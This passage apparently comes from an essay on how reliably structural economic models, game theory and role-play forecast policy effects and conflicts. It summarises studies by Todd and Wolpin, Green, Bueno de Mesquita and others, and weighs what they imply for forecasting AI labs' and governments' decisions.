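Other tests of this kind have had mixed results. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan studied Indian schools that paid teachers by the day and checked their attendance with cameras. They estimated their model only on those schools, and it accurately forecast attendance at schools without the scheme. Todd and Wolpin also cite two comparisons of structural models with simpler statistical ones. In the first, the structural model was better at forecasting how many workers at one firm would accept a bonus to retire. In the second, it was better at forecasting white-collar employment among young men but worse for blue-collar employment.

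### Whether the fixed numbers stay fixed

All these forecasts treat some numbers, such as families' tastes or firms' costs, as unaffected by changes in policy. In *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (2007), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez tested this assumption for the models central banks use. They estimated such a model for the American economy but let its supposedly fixed numbers vary over time. They found strong evidence that the numbers describing the central bank's behaviour had drifted, as had those describing how firms and households set prices.

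The drift in pricing was correlated with inflation. Many of these models give each firm a fixed chance of changing its price in any quarter. If the chance is 25%, a price lasts four quarters on average. But an outdated price costs a firm more when inflation is high, so the firm has reason to change its prices more often, which might raise the chance to 40%. If so, that chance depends on policy, and Lucas's critique applies to the structural model as well.

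Drift in a model's estimated parameters can also mean that the model has left something out. Todd and Wolpin describe a study by Angelucci and Attanasio of how urban Mexican families spent Progresa payments. The share of their budgets spent on food rose, although a model fitted to families without the payments predicted that it would fall, because families usually spend a smaller share on food as they grow richer. The model's parameter estimates for the recipients also changed substantially once the payments began.

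The programme paid the women in each household, and Angelucci and Attanasio suspected that this had given wives more say over spending. They checked households headed by single women, who had no husband to bargain with, and found that the numbers stayed stable there. A forecaster who treated each family as one agent might therefore have thought that its tastes had changed, when control of its money had probably shifted. A rule that gave a lab's safety team a veto could similarly mislead forecasters who treat the lab as one agent.

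The same model can forecast well in one place and poorly in another. Lise, Seitz and Smith modelled a Canadian experiment that topped up the earnings of long-term welfare recipients who found full-time work. They fitted the model to recipients who did not get the offer. Its forecasts of how many would move into work were accurate for British Columbia but too high for New Brunswick. When they refitted it with data from both groups, the estimates changed only for New Brunswick. Without the experiment, a forecaster would have had little way of knowing which province's forecast to trust.

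### Game theorists and role-players

Many forecasts about labs and governments concern a single decision by a few parties with a lot at stake. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes a similar case in New Zealand, where the government had split up its electricity generator. Contact Energy, a competitor, wanted to know how firms would behave in the new market, so its executives played the managers of rival companies in trading simulations. The executives found the results so strange that they ignored them. They then tried game theory, which a manager recalled as "no help at all", and later found that the role-play had been right.

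To compare the methods properly, Green gave people descriptions of six real conflicts and a list of possible decisions for each. Some participants used only their own judgement. Others, mostly students, acted out the conflict in groups, and Green took each group's decision as its forecast. Game theorists made the third set of forecasts. The table gives the percentage that were correct:

| Conflict | Chance | Judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
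|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists seek financial support from a government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| A manufacturer proposes a distribution deal | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| American football players want a share of revenue | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
| A steel company considers new plants | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
| A drug company decides what to do about a disputed drug | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |
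| Average | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 |

The game theorists' lead over unaided judgement came from the drug company case. In the other five conflicts, according to Green's later article *Role Play Works*, they were right 28% of the time, against 27% for unaided judgement. The drug's consumers had no part in the decision, so the company's board was in effect choosing alone, and there was little strategic interaction to analyse. The economist Herbert Gintis told Green that predicting individual conflicts is "not what game theory is good at". Gintis argues that people calculate their own interests in anonymous markets but behave quite differently when they deal with one another directly.

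Green tested three more conflicts, including an escalating international dispute, because critics could object that he had picked ones that did not suit game theory. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) reports that across eight conflicts, game theorists were right 31% of the time, students using their own judgement 32%, and role-players 62%.

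Ghemawat and McGahan, who studied price competition between electricity companies, thought game theory should forecast best when a few players know each other well and meet repeatedly, as the frontier labs do. Green counted three of the original conflicts as meeting these conditions (the football players, the steel company and the nurses). The game theorists averaged 34% accuracy on them, compared with 41% for unaided judgement and 30% for chance.

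The choice of experts is a more serious problem. Green approached 558 game theorists and received usable forecasts from 21. They spent about 40 minutes on each conflict, and neither more time nor more experience made them noticeably more accurate. They also seem to have used little game theory. Five economics students rated how far the game theorists' explanations applied it, and the average was 2.2 out of 10. Forecasts whose explanations showed more knowledge of game theory were right 48% of the time, against 33% for the rest, although the difference could be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows what game theorists can do in under an hour, but it is a much weaker test of a model that someone has written out and solved.

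J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher who was not involved in the early race model, argues in his commentary *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment* that biases in the experiment's design favoured game theory and that its gain over unaided judgement may be illusory. Armstrong is not neutral, because his own earlier studies supplied much of the data on role playing and unaided judgement. Other kinds of expert did no better than the game theorists, however. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, reports that experts without a formal method were right about one time in three, and that forecasters who systematically compared the conflict with similar past cases were right 45% of the time.

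### A claim of 90% accuracy

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist (not the co-author of the 2026 race model), has a much better reputation for forecasting with game theory. His model starts with interviews in which experts on a dispute list everyone who has a say in it. The experts place each player's position on a numerical scale and rate the player's influence and how much the issue matters to that player. A program then simulates rounds of bargaining in which the players press one another to change position.

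Bueno de Mesquita cites a CIA assessment that put the model's accuracy at about 90%. Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst who had worked with a version of the model, reported that the agency's ordinary analysts were also usually right on the same questions, but that the model predicted the exact outcome about twice as often. If both were usually right, the questions may have been easier than Green's, where random guessing would be right 27% of the time, so the 90% is not comparable with Green's figures.

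Some of the credit may also belong to the experts. Suppose three American officials disagree about how strict chip controls should be, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Official | Position | Influence × importance |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | 90 | 40 |
| Trade | 20 | 30 |
| President | 50 | 30 |

The weighted average of their positions is 57, which takes no game theory to calculate. In *The European Union Decides* (2006), Christopher Achen compared forecasts of European Union laws with the actual outcomes and found that an average of this sort did at least as well as most of the more elaborate bargaining models. This result supports asking experts for structured information, but it is not evidence that the simulated bargaining adds much.

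Green found little independent evidence for game-theoretic forecasts in general. Green's request for evidence, sent to 474 addresses of game theorists, drew 18 replies, none of which contained anything substantive. One respondent said that his own predictions about Northern Ireland had mostly come true.

### How labs and states compare

The Mexican forecast covered many similar families, so individual surprises largely averaged out. If each of 1,000 children has a 75% chance of attending school, the share who attend will almost certainly be between 72% and 78%. But if a single lab or government has a 75% chance of complying with a pause, a forecaster with a perfect model will still be wrong about it one time in four. Labs do have many customers, so a merger simulation might predict how subscription prices would change if two labs merged.

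Prices were also easier to measure in the successful tests, since painkillers had shop prices and working children had wages. The prices that labs pay for chips and charge for access to their models are known, and Anthropic now has a share price. But no market price measures how much a lab values being first, or what a government would give up to slow a rival.

Some forecasts succeeded even though the changes were large. Progresa's payments came to about a quarter of the average family's income, and the Swedish merger raised prices by 40%. The size of the change seems to have mattered less than whether the forecaster could relate the new situation to something already in the data, as Heckman stressed. A tax on computing power resembles a rise in chip prices, which labs have faced before, so a forecaster could treat it much as Todd and Wolpin treated the subsidy. No lab or state has a record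 of facing anything equivalent to an international ban on training larger models.

The best forecasts also looked only a year or two ahead. When Todd and Wolpin simulated families from the day of marriage, using no later information, they predicted attendance rates for older children that were 6 to 10 percentage points too low. AI labs' products, owners and rivals change much faster than rural families' circumstances.

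The conflicts Green studied are probably a closer guide to a one-off government decision than any of the market studies, and role-play was by far the most accurate way to forecast them. But Green's role-players were people, and language models role-playing the AI race often respond to different facts than people do.

Forecasts can fail even with good data. Airlines sell tickets to many passengers at recorded prices and presumably want profit, yet the standard simulations failed, partly because the airlines did not compete as the model assumed. Forecasts about labs, such as those from Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, are also uncertain mainly because it is unclear how rivals will treat one another. Economists can search years of airline fares for signs that firms were holding back from competing, but labs have left only a handful of pauses and delays to study.
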